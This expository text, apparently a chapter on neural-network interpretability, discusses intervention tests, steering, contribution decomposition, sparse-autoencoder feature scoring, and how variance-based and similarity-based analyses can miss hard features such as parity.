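A feature's role in a trained network may not be the one the researchers intended, so they have to measure it. The simplest way is to work from outside the network, changing one input feature while keeping the others fixed and recording how the output changes. In the network that outputs bit A and the parity of W, X, Y and Z, flipping A should reverse only the first output. Flipping any one of the four parity bits should reverse only the second, and flipping a noise bit should change neither.

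Pictures are almost as easy to change in just one respect if a program draws them, because it can redraw the same object in the same place in another colour. Text is much harder to change in this way.

### Changing one concept in a text

To test whether an applicant's gender affects how a language model rates a personal statement, we need two versions of the statement that differ only in the applicant's gender, and someone has to decide what else may change with it. For CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark, people edited short restaurant reviews by hand. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated such pairs automatically in *LIBERTy*.

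They call features of a text "concepts". If x is the original text and x′ the changed one, the effect of the change on a model f is

effect = f(x′) − f(x),

where f returns a probability for each possible answer. Suppose a model rates an applicant as weak, qualified or outstanding with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the change of gender turns these into 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The effect is then (0.2, 0, −0.2). Adding up the three numbers without their signs gives a sensitivity of 0.4, on a scale that ends at 2.

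Each text starts as a list of concept values from a causal model, in which some concepts influence others. GPT-4o turns the list into a text of 300 to 350 words, using a template and details about an invented author. Toker and colleagues produce the changed text by setting one concept to a new value, recomputing the concepts that depend on it and running GPT-4o again. They keep the template, the author's details and the random noise the same, and remove randomness from GPT-4o's choice of words. The three datasets concern job applicants, diseases described in forum posts, and nurses' risk of violence at work.

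This procedure holds the background fixed but not the other concepts. In the causal model for applicants, gender influences an applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. Changing the gender can therefore change the education that the text describes. A model that ignored gender and judged applicants only by education would still show an effect of gender in this benchmark, although gender would have no role in the model under the definition used here. To measure the role, we would have to change the gender and keep education and experience at their original values.

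Toker and colleagues measured the sensitivity of five models. They trained the first three in the table on texts from the benchmark and only prompted the other two. The last row gives the size of the effect that the causal model itself produces.

| Model | Race, violence | Gender, violence | Race, applicants | Gender, applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| T5 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
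| Qwen-2.5 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Effect in the data | 0.48 | 1.27 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

The two prompted models were mostly less sensitive to race and gender than the trained models. The paper attributes this to deliberate choices in their later training, but the evidence for that explanation is thin. Neither prompted model had learned the benchmark's invented link between gender and violence, so neither would be expected to reproduce it. Both were also less sensitive to headaches and general weakness in the disease texts, a reaction developers would have little reason to suppress. And GPT-4o was the most sensitive of the five models to race in the violence texts.

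The changed text is available only in a benchmark, so Toker and colleagues also compared eight methods that estimate concept effects without it. The best one finds a similar text in which the concept already has the new value and compares the model's answers to the two texts. It ordered pairs of effects correctly 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A method that erases the concept from the model's internal activity scored 46%, though the researchers could apply it only to the disease texts and to models whose internals are open. Intervening on activity can therefore give quite different results from changing the input.

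### Steering a feature's value

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (*Representation with a Capital 'r'*, 2024) distinguish information that a system encodes from information that it uses, and propose telling them apart by perturbing the system's activity. Lampinen and colleagues ran this kind of test on one of the networks they had trained on bit strings.

They started from a linear regression that predicts the network's activity from a feature's value. The regression predicts one pattern of activity for strings in which the feature is 1 and another for strings in which it is 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives a difference vector, d. For a feature with two values, a regression with a constant term predicts the average activity for each value, so d points from the average for 0 to the average for 1.

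The researchers then took the activity φ(I) of every test string, added a multiple of d and let the network finish its computation from

φ′(I) = φ(I) + αd.

A positive α should turn answers of 0 into 1, and a negative α should do the reverse. When α is 1 or −1, the change is as large as the distance between the two averages, so the researchers expected it to flip every answer.

Moving the activity along the difference vector for A flipped the network's answer about A for every string and never changed its answer about parity. Moving the activity along the vector for parity flipped every parity answer and changed the answers about A only when the move was extremely large. The parity answers flipped after much smaller moves than the answers about A did, because parity accounts for less of the variation in the activity.

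The arithmetic of the last layer explains both the separation and the exception. The network computes each answer from a score z = w·φ + b, where w holds the weights of that output. Adding αd changes the score by the same amount, α(w·d), for every string. Suppose both scores lie near 10 or −10, and adding the parity vector once raises the parity score by 20 and the score for A by 0.5. Adding it once flips the parity answers from 0 to 1, but the answers about A don't change until we add it about 20 times. The test therefore works at ordinary strengths even if the two directions are only nearly independent.

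These results agree with the four-row table. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the patterns they found are sufficient to change the behaviour and specific to one feature.

The test covered only one network, though, and it changed the last hidden layer, which is the easiest place to intervene. The answers are one weighted sum away from that layer, so no later hidden layer can undo or redirect the change. The test also shows only that adding d is enough to change an answer. To learn whether the network depends on that direction, we would have to remove it and see whether the answers fail.

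### The two sides of a unit

In neuroscientists' terms, every hidden unit has a receptive field, meaning whatever makes it active, and a projective field, meaning whatever its activity changes later in the network. If we record only activity, we see only the receptive field.

Suppose three units feed directly into the score for "red".

| Unit | Activity | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the score |
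|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | −5 |

The most active of the three units contributes nothing to the score, the least active contributes the most, and the third lowers it. If all three are active whenever a picture contains red, a decoder can detect red from any of them, but their activity alone doesn't show how differently they affect the score.

In a deep network, a unit affects the output through further layers, so no single weight measures its effect. We could estimate the effect by multiplying the unit's activity by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the activity changes slightly. This estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the output y equals the unit's activity h until h reaches 1, then stays at 1. If h is 5, a small change in h doesn't change y, so the gradient is 0 and so is the estimate. But removing the unit would lower y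 from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients avoid the problem by adding up the effect along a path from a baseline to the actual input. If t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, the contribution of unit j is

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ) (dhⱼ/dt) dt.

The first factor measures how the unit affects the output, and the second measures how the input affects the unit. In the example, h rises steadily from 0 to 5, so dh/dt is 5. The gradient is 1 for the first fifth of the path and 0 after that, so the contribution is 5 × 1/5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. If all information passes through one layer, the contributions of its units add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline.

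### Contribution decomposition in an image network

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, applied integrated gradients to the hidden units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each of 50,000 pictures, they calculated how much every unit contributed to the score of the class that the network ranked highest, approximating the path with ten steps. A convolutional network repeats each unit across the picture, and the copies together are called a channel. The researchers added up the contributions within each channel to get one number per channel for each picture.

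At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activity was, and they became more concentrated with depth. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the score at some positions also tended to strongly lower it at others, but this tendency weakened in later layers.

Melander and colleagues next looked for channels that act together. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the table of contributions, rather than on the network's activity as is usual. Each entry in the dictionary it learned, which they call a mode, is a weighted group of channels, and the autoencoder rebuilds the contributions for a picture from a few modes. For comparison, they trained another autoencoder on activity. The two captured almost the same share of the variation in their own data, on average 85% for contributions and 84% for activity.

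To test the modes, they picked the one that correlated best with each class, for all 1,000 classes, and intervened on its most heavily weighted channels. They either removed those channels (ablation) or kept only those channels (preservation). If a mode contains the channels the network uses to recognize a class, ablation should destroy accuracy on that class and leave other classes largely unaffected, while preservation should maintain accuracy on that class and destroy it on the others.

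In the black widow spider example, removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and hardly affected other classes. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Across classes, contribution modes identified the necessary and sufficient channels more reliably than activity modes. With contribution modes, removing fewer channels was enough to eliminate recognition of a class. Their advantage in ablation grew sharply between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network.

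Contribution modes also correlated more closely with the classes, particularly in the middle layers, but this result is less convincing because the researchers measured contributions towards the highest-scoring class. The contributions therefore contain information about the network's answer that the activity may lack. The ablation results don't have this weakness, since removing a channel has the same effect on the network however the researchers chose it.

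A vision transformer provided the clearest case in which channels' activity was misleading about their effect. In the activity passed between blocks, activity modes correlated with classes even better than contribution modes did. But in the deeper half of the network, removing an activity mode's channels hurt other classes more than the class the mode correlated with. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these channels carry information about a class but act against it, as inhibitory neurons can.

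However, a role belongs to a feature of the input, and a class is an output. Melander and colleagues moved from classes toward features by tracing the modes back to the pixels. Two modes that correlated with violins picked out things like shiny wood and hands, including in pictures of other classes. The evidence consists of a few example pictures, and to measure the role of shiny wood we would still need to change the wood and see whether the output changes.

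### Input and output entries in language models

Researchers have drawn the same distinction for the dictionary entries that sparse autoencoders learn from language models. They usually label an entry by collecting the texts that activate it most, so the label describes only what activates the entry.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each entry a separate score for each side. Both scores start from a list of the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the entry would promote most if it acted directly on the model's output. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the entry most strongly that are also on this list. For the output score, the researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," and strongly amplify the entry. They then take the token from the list that the model ranks highest and calculate

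(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability.

The output score is the increase in this number over its value without the intervention.

One study scored 100 randomly chosen entries in every layer of two Gemma-2 models, 2,600 in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger. Entries in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Entries in between scored low on both, and only a few entries in any layer scored high on both.

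An entry in layer 8 of a model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately did not visibly affect the topic. Amplifying it further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". An entry in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

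Keeping only entries with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in the steered texts, from 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4. This is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether an entry promotes those tokens. AxBench is a better test because it also rates whether the text is fluent and follows instructions. Arad and colleagues report AxBench scores two to three times as high as earlier ones for the same kind of steering, but most of that comparison uses another team's figures. In their own runs, discarding entries with output scores below 0.1 raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Putting the request in the prompt instead scored about 1.07 in both cases.

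An entry with a low output score may still have a role, because the score measures only how strongly the entry directly promotes a fixed list of tokens. An entry that helps the model copy whatever word came earlier would have no such list, just as the selector's effect has no fixed direction. Entries in the middle layers may also act mainly through later layers.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues compared verbal descriptions of entries and neurons. Some descriptions were based on the texts that activated the entry, and others on the tokens it promoted. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the entry and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the entry more strongly on average. In the output test, the researchers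 amplified the entry and two random ones separately to produce three sets of texts, and another language model had to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, while those based on promoted tokens usually did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15% to 30%. Combining the methods worked best overall. For example, one feature was active on sentences about business competition and promoted words related to war. Together, these facts suggest that it handles phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would have revealed alone.

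The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 entries. The descriptions were similar in 41 cases. In 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23 the output description was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13 had no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common across all entries.

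An entry's effects on the output can also show that the record of what activates it is incomplete. Some entries are called "dead" because no text in a large collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new inputs from the tokens that such entries promote or suppress, and activated 576 of 1,850 dead entries.

### Causes that an intervention hides

Interventions are better evidence of a feature's role than activity is, but they can also mislead. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces several of the problems to an idea that underlies most intervention methods and that the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. In its simplest version, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause.

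This criterion fails when several causes are each sufficient. If either of two units is enough to produce the answer "red", removing them one at a time suggests that neither matters, just as suppressing one feature at a time did for the rule "red or circle".

A strong intervention can cause the opposite error by making one cause look like the only one. Suppose units u and v each have an activity of 0 or 0.6, and the output is 1 if their sum exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. Normally, both units must be active for the output to be 1, so the rule is AND. Setting u to 5 makes the output 1, and setting it to −5 makes the output 0, whatever v does. From these two interventions, we would conclude that u alone determines the output. If we set u to 0.6 instead, we would see that the output still depends on v.

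In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the others, so a researcher may mistake one of several mechanisms behind a behaviour for the only one. Philosophers call this problem preemption. Repeating the test at several strengths, including those within the unit's normal range, gives some protection.

A hidden unit can also affect a second unit that affects the output, yet have no effect on the output itself. Mueller illustrates this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

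Measuring effects on a network's output can show what a feature contributes without showing how the network computes it. Earlier researchers had looked for the parts of a small language model, Pythia 70M, that make it predict "4" after items numbered 1 to 3. They found an entry that promotes the next item in a series, but nothing that fed into it, because their method kept only parts that affected the final prediction. Mueller repeated the analysis with that entry's activity as the target and found how the model computes it. Entries for particular numbers fed into entries for lists of numbers, which fed into entries for increasing sequences.

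Other parts of a network can also make up for what a researcher removes. In the vision transformer, Melander and colleagues found that removing an entire MLP or attention layer from one block reduced performance by only about 10%. They explain that connections around the layer still carry information from earlier blocks. Removing a few channels of such a layer is unlikely to reduce performance more than removing all of it, so a small loss is weak evidence of what those channels normally contribute. Later layers might also contribute more than usual after a removal, but this experiment doesn't show whether they do.

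### Activity outside its normal range

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to how it normally works. When Arad and colleagues amplified the "hair" entry too strongly, the model wrote "hair" over and over. This shows that the entry can make the model more likely to write the word, but not what it contributes to an ordinary sentence.

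Removing activity raises the same difficulty. Many units are rarely at zero, and Mueller notes that researchers generally don't consider it sound to set such units to zero. Zeroing makes more sense for the entries of a sparse autoencoder, which are zero most of the time. For other units, researchers can substitute the unit's average activity or copy its value from another input, as in the interchange interventions that test whole models of a network. Copying keeps the unit within its normal range, but the copied value and the rest of the activity may still form a combination that no input produces.

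Intervention strength also has to be comparable across units. Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered at four strengths and matched how much each intervention changed the model's predictions overall. Without such matching, one unit might look more effective than another only because the researcher applied a stronger intervention to it.

### Choosing what to intervene on

Before intervening, a researcher has to pick a candidate feature, usually with the same methods whose results the intervention is supposed to check. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that most targets come from regression, clustering or a search for the directions in which activity varies most. If these methods overlook a feature, researchers won't test it. An intervention can therefore confirm that a candidate matters without showing that the list of candidates is complete.

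Correlation is also a poor guide to which candidates have the largest effect. Researchers commonly rank dictionary entries by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour, then steer with the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that this was not the best choice across several steering methods and tasks. Entries whose directions closely resembled that of a decoder for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so keeping only the top few can leave out useful ones.

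In the 2024 steering test, the researchers avoided this difficulty because they had built the task and knew that parity was there to find. Someone without that knowledge might look at the main directions of activity, find only A, and confirm with a perfect intervention that it controls an answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible before ending the search. In this network, no ordinary change along the direction for A affects the second answer, so the researcher would see that this answer was still unexplained and keep looking.

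## What equal roles do not settle about internal representations

Bit A and the parity of four other bits have the same role in the network that outputs both, but a plot of its last hidden layer shows only A. Lampinen and colleagues measured this imbalance using variance explained, the share of the variation in a network's activity that a linear regression can predict from one feature's value.

### Variance explained

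A decoder predicts a feature from activity. Variance explained works in the opposite direction, from the feature value f(I) to the activity φ(I). After subtracting the average activity, the researcher finds the matrix W whose predictions W f(I) come closest to φ(I), and then calculates

R² = 1 − Σ‖φ(I) − W f(I)‖² / Σ‖φ(I)‖².

Both sums run over the test inputs, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared values across units. If the feature determines the activity completely, R² is 1. If knowing the feature doesn't help predict the activity, R² is about 0. It can fall slightly below 0 because the researchers fit W on one set of inputs and test it on another. When features are independent, their shares don't overlap.

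Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 has an activity of 3 when an easy feature is present and −3 when it is absent. Unit 2 has an activity of 1 when a hard feature is present and −1 when it is absent. If the features are independent and each is present half the time, the units have variances of 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the total variance and the hard one 10%. An output layer that uses the sign of each unit can still identify both features perfectly.

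An intervention flips an answer by pushing a unit past zero, which takes a shift of more than 3 for the easy feature but more than 1 for the hard one. The steering test showed the same pattern, as smaller shifts flipped the parity answers.

We can change these shares without affecting the output. If we triple the activity of unit 2 and divide its outgoing weight by three, its contribution to the output stays the same, but each feature now explains 50% of the variance. If we instead add a third unit that takes the values 10 and −10 at random and has an outgoing weight of zero, the total variance rises from 10 to 110. The easy feature's share falls to 8% and the hard feature's to less than 1%. Equal roles don't determine how much variance each feature explains, so we have to look at trained networks to find out which codes they learn.

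### The gap in the binary task

In the 2025 follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues, A explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and parity explained only around 5%. The remaining variation isn't necessarily useful to the network. With only two outputs, at most two of the layer's 64 dimensions can affect the scores, and activity in the others can vary without changing them.

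The gap kept growing after the network had fully learned A. The variance that A explained continued to rise, especially while accuracy on parity was improving fastest, so learning the hard feature made the easy one more dominant. Lampinen and colleagues call this a cooperative pressure but don't establish its cause.

Individual units showed the same imbalance. Most responded to A, and even the units that carried information about parity tended to carry more about A. A researcher who labelled each unit by its strongest feature could therefore miss parity almost entirely.

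Two computations that share units can still be separable. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They tested whether one removal could impair the first task of a pair and spare the second, while another removal did the reverse. In one type of network, their score for this kind of separation was 0 when they removed units. It rose to 0.37 when they removed directions of activity at right angles to each other, and to 0.47 when the directions could be at any angle.

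### Learning order and the many codes for parity

One possible cause of the gap is that networks learn A first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on parity alone until they had learned it, then added A to the training. The gap narrowed, but A soon overtook parity and still explained more variance at the end.

Another possible cause is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in many ways. All the simple ways of representing A are linear transformations of one another, so a regression from A detects any of them, but a regression from parity can miss a unit that helps to compute parity. For example, a unit might hold the sum s of the four parity bits. When the parity is odd, s is 1 or 3 equally often and averages 2. When it is even, s is 0, 2 or 4 and also averages 2, so parity explains none of the unit's variance.

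To include such activity, the researchers replaced the parity value in the regression with 16 indicators, one for each setting of the four bits. Any function of those bits, including s, is a weighted sum of the indicators.

| Training | Regression from parity alone | Regression from all 16 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Large gap | Gap still quite large |
| Parity first, then A | Smaller gap | No gap, or a slight lead for the parity bits |

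The gap disappeared only when the researchers changed both the training order and the regression. They conclude that it arises partly because of learning order and partly because there are more ways to represent a hard feature than an easy one.

However, the regression from all 16 settings counts any activity that depends on the four bits, whether or not the network uses it. Even before training, those settings explained more variance than A did. Closing the gap this way shows that the four bits can drive as much activity as A, but it doesn't show that the network represents the computed parity value as strongly as A. The correction also requires knowing which inputs matter, and researchers rarely know that for a language model or a brain.

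### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

The gap between A and parity was larger in deeper networks and in those with smaller starting weights, while width made little difference. Changing the optimiser didn't affect the pattern unless dropout was also added.

With dropout, networks trained by plain gradient descent still favoured A. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, a moderate amount of dropout left parity slightly ahead at the end of training. A was still dominant earlier, when accuracy on parity had reached 90–95%. The transformers trained on letter sequences kept roughly the same ranking of features with dropout. According to the 2025 follow-up, the biases generally persist under dropout, which fits the results for the transformers better than those for the small networks trained with Adam.

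In pictures of single objects, the plain CNNs represented colour most strongly, as we would expect if easy features dominate. The ResNets also learned colour first, but shape soon overtook it and ended up represented most strongly, so learning order alone can't explain the final ranking. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that connections that skip layers may favour features that need information from a larger area. But adding such connections to the networks for bit strings didn't change their preference for A.

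The advantage of shape in the ResNets also depended on other aspects of the pictures. It shrank when the researchers reduced the ten possible answers for each feature to two. When they then added two irrelevant objects to each picture, colour and texture overtook shape. The networks still had to report the same three features of one object, so the features' roles in the task had not changed.

The number of possible answers also affected how much variance a feature explained in language tasks. Near the output, a sentence's emotional tone, which had three possible values, explained more variance than its tense, which had two. This is unsurprising, because the network needs a separate output score for each answer. However, features with different numbers of values fail the exchange test, so this isn't a case of equal roles with unequal representations.

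Part of the lower variance for rare features also follows from their rarity. If a feature is present with probability p, and the average activity patterns with and without it are a distance d apart, it contributes a variance of p(1 − p)d². This is 0.25d² for a feature present half the time and 0.09d² for one present a tenth of the time, so the rarer feature contributes 64% less variance even when d is the same for both.

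The ranking can also differ between layers of the same network. The bracket transformers had an encoder that processed the string and a decoder that produced the answers. At the end of the encoder, the greatest nesting depth explained the most variance. Just before the output, the type of the first bracket explained more than the features that depended on nesting. A claim that a network represents one feature more strongly than another therefore has to specify the layer.

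### Losing a feature by keeping the largest components

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping only the first component of the two-unit code would preserve the easy feature and erase the hard one.

Lampinen and colleagues did the same with one of their trained networks. With two components, the network's accuracy was perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only with at least four components. When the researchers removed the largest components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

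When the network had only one easy feature to learn, parity was visible in a plot of the third component. Each additional easy feature moved parity one component later, so with four easy features it appeared on the sixth. A researcher who looks at only two or three components is therefore more likely to miss a hard feature when the network has more easy features to learn.

Variance can be a poor guide to importance in language models too. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) examined the activity that GPT-2 passes from one block of layers to the next. After the third block, two of the 768 dimensions captured 90% of the variance. Keeping eight dimensions preserved about 95% of the variance, but the model's perplexity was 3,441, meaning it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 3,441 equally likely ones.

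The paper's explanation is less convincing. The paper defines importance as variance times sensitivity (how much a small change affects the output), and finds that average sensitivity is about equal across dimensions. Importance should then be as concentrated as variance, unless sensitivity differs greatly between tokens.

*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that next-token prediction in six models needed 70–90% of the available dimensions. The directions with the most variance had no causal effect where variance was most concentrated. But in the bit-string network, the dominant direction controlled the answer about A. High variance may therefore indicate either an important feature or activity that does not affect the output, and only an intervention can distinguish the two.

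Sparse autoencoders may have a similar weakness, because they are trained to reconstruct activity with low squared error. An autoencoder that reconstructed only unit 1 in the two-unit code would capture 90% of the variance but lose the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues raise this as a concern but didn't test autoencoders.

### Similarity between networks

Representational similarity analysis compares two networks without matching their units. For each network, the researcher measures the distance between the activity patterns produced by every pair of inputs. If the two lists of distances correlate strongly, the networks count as similar.

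The table applies this to the two-unit network and to two networks that each have only one of its units.

| The two inputs differ in | Distance with both units | Easy unit only | Hard unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The hard feature | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The easy feature | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both features | 6.3 | 6 | 2 |

If the four kinds of pair are equally common, the network with both units has a correlation of 0.96 with the easy-only network but only 0.22 with the hard-only one, even though it shares one feature with each.

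Lampinen and colleagues found that trained networks computing both an easy and a hard feature had internal representations much like those of networks computing only the easy feature, and quite unlike those of networks computing only the hard one. The representations of networks trained on the same set of hard features were less similar to each other than to those of networks trained on easier features of the same bits. The researchers trained five networks for each combination of features. In the 2024 experiments, two other ways of measuring distance and correlation gave qualitatively similar results.

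Networks that perform the same task can have very different internal representations, partly because a hard feature can be encoded in many ways. Each network may use different intermediate steps, which spread the activity over different dimensions. Networks that compute easy features have fewer ways to differ.

This causes a problem for neuroscientists, who often use how well one person's brain activity predicts another's as an upper limit, or noise ceiling, on how well a model could do. In the comparison above, the easy-feature networks matched the hard-feature networks better than the hard-feature networks matched each other. By that standard, an easy-feature network would pass as an excellent model of a hard-feature network, although it can't solve the same task.

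### Later learning and the word "bias"

Differences in variance can also affect what another network learns. For example, Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on their networks' activity, and these classifiers relied more on the easy feature when both features predicted the label well.

The two-unit code suggests a reason. If both features predict the label weakly and equally well, the best linear classifier gives the hard unit three times the weight to compensate for its smaller activity, so both features contribute equally. If both predict the label perfectly, many weights fit the training data, and gradient descent tends towards those that separate the classes by the widest margin. These give the easy unit three times the weight of the hard unit. Because the easy unit's activity is also three times as large, the easy feature contributes nine times as much to the score and determines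 the answer whenever the features conflict. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

One could object to calling this gap a bias, because the features require different computations and the amount of variance affects how large an intervention has to be. In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues sympathize with this objection but reply that the differences lead to biased conclusions about a system, whether or not the representations themselves should be called biased.

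This is a good defence of the warning about methods. It is less helpful if "bias" means that the network has departed from a correct representation, because the definition of a role does not require features with equal roles to explain equal variance. The mistake is to infer a feature's importance from its variance.

### When function constrains representation

Representations can change far more than by rescaling two units while the outputs stay the same. Braun and colleagues, for example, gave a network a hidden representation shaped like an elephant without changing its outputs. When they moved a linear network's weights through solutions with identical outputs, a decoder trained on the original hidden activity quickly became inaccurate. The same representation can also support different functions, because different output weights can map it to different outputs.

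Braun and colleagues then asked what might narrow the choice of internal representation. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise does, because both depend only on the overall function from input to output. For example, a network with two weights might have hidden activity w₁x and output w₂w₁x. If w₁w₂ = 1, the output always equals x, whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. Adding noise to x changes the output by exactly that noise in both cases, although the hidden activity is ten times larger in the second.

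Noise in the weights does distinguish them. Suppose x is 1 or −1, and we add independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² to each weight. The expected squared error is

σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴.

The term in parentheses is 2 when the weights are 1 and 1, and 100.01 when they are 10 and 0.1. The two networks produce identical outputs without noise, but the balanced one is far more robust to noise.

For a full linear network, the expected error grows with the total size of the hidden activity plus that of the output weights. Braun and colleagues proved that all solutions that minimise this sum have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. The training data therefore determine the hidden activity except for a rotation or reflection.

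In the two-unit example, suppose each unit must produce an output of 1 or −1. A unit with activity ±a then needs an outgoing weight of 1/a, and the sum of the squared activity and squared weight, a² + 1/a², is smallest when a = 1. Both features would then explain 50% of the variance, so under this kind of robustness, features with equal roles would also have equal variance. The argument doesn't apply to A and parity, because a linear network can't compute parity and the theory doesn't account for what a network needs to compute it.

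Braun and colleagues tested nonlinear networks on handwritten digits. They rearranged a trained network's hidden activity for 1,024 pictures into an image of two elephants without changing any of its answers on the training set. In other networks, they rescaled units, duplicated them or added units with no effect on the output. These changes didn't reduce accuracy, but when the researchers added noise to the weights, the altered networks generally lost accuracy faster than the originals. Networks with duplicated units lost less than the other altered ones because some of the noise averaged out.

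These results describe which solutions exist but don't show which ones training finds. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) analyse a type of deep linear network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using random samples of the data. They prove that two such networks learn the same representation up to a rotation, even if their depths, widths and training data differ. Most of the best solutions don't have this property, so the agreement must come from the training procedure. Their proof also suggests at least six ways the agreement can fail.

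Nonlinear networks with the same behaviour can have different internal representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so a single image shows a network's behaviour on every input. One network that drew a skull represented the skull's symmetry internally, while networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull usually represented its two sides through separate pathways. The researchers could see the difference when they changed individual weights and watched how the picture changed.

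### Two meanings of functional similarity

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. This seems to conflict with the work of Braun and colleagues because of how Almudévar and Ortega define "functional".

Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations of an input X, and let Y be the correct answer to a task. Almudévar and Ortega call the representations functionally similar for that task if

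I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

Here I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) is the information about Y that Z₂ adds once we know Z₁. Neither representation has information about the answer Y that the other lacks. Representational similarity is the same condition with the whole input X in place of Y.

If two representations contain the same information about the input, they also contain the same information about any answer that the input determines. The reverse is not always true, because a task may need only part of the input. If one network represents colour and shape while another represents colour and texture, they are functionally similar for a colour task but not representationally similar.

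This definition doesn't require the networks to give the same answers. Two networks could have identical hidden activity while one network's output layer gives the easy feature and the other's gives the hard one. Almudévar and Ortega would call the representations functionally similar for either task, but under Lampinen and colleagues' definition the networks perform different computations. The theorem is therefore compatible with the finding that one representation can support several functions.

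Researchers can rarely measure information exactly, so Almudévar and Ortega limit how one representation may be transformed into the other. Whether two codes count as the same then depends on which transformations we allow. For example, our original code has activities of ±3 and ±1, and a balanced code has ±1 for both features. A linear transformation converts each code perfectly into the other, giving a similarity of 1. If we allow only rotations, reflections and one overall change of scale, the best match explains 80% of the variance.

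To measure functional similarity, the researchers use a method called stitching, in which they train a small layer to convert one network's activity into a form that the other network's output layer can use. They divide the resulting accuracy by the second network's normal accuracy, repeat the test in the opposite direction, and keep the lower score. They test both directions because one representation may contain everything in the other and more.

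In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image networks, the probability of a functional score above 0.95 approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1. High functional scores were also common at low representational similarity. The experiments cover only image networks trained with labels, and each comparison was between networks of the same general kind, so they don't show how well the measures work for transformers.

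### Computing on encrypted values

Homomorphic encryption is the extreme case in which systems behave the same but their internal activity is unrelated. In a simple example using parity, a system draws four new random key bits for each input and adds a different one to each of W, X, Y and Z modulo 2. Each encrypted bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the original bit was.

The system can still calculate with the encrypted bits. Their parity equals the parity of the original bits plus the parity of the key, modulo 2, so adding the key's parity again leaves the original parity. Until this last step, neither the original parity nor the 16 possible settings of the four original bits explain any of the variance in the encrypted activity. Even if the system also stores the key, a linear decoder can't recover the original parity, because it depends jointly on the encrypted bits and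 the key.

This simple scheme works only for addition modulo 2. Fully homomorphic encryption can carry out any calculation made of additions and multiplications, but it is slow, which Lampinen and colleagues suggest may help explain why brains and trained networks use simpler codes. The similarities that researchers often find between these systems may arise because efficient computation and learning lead them to the same solutions, or because the comparisons mostly detect the easy features that all of them learn.

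## Whether input-output behaviour is enough to define computation

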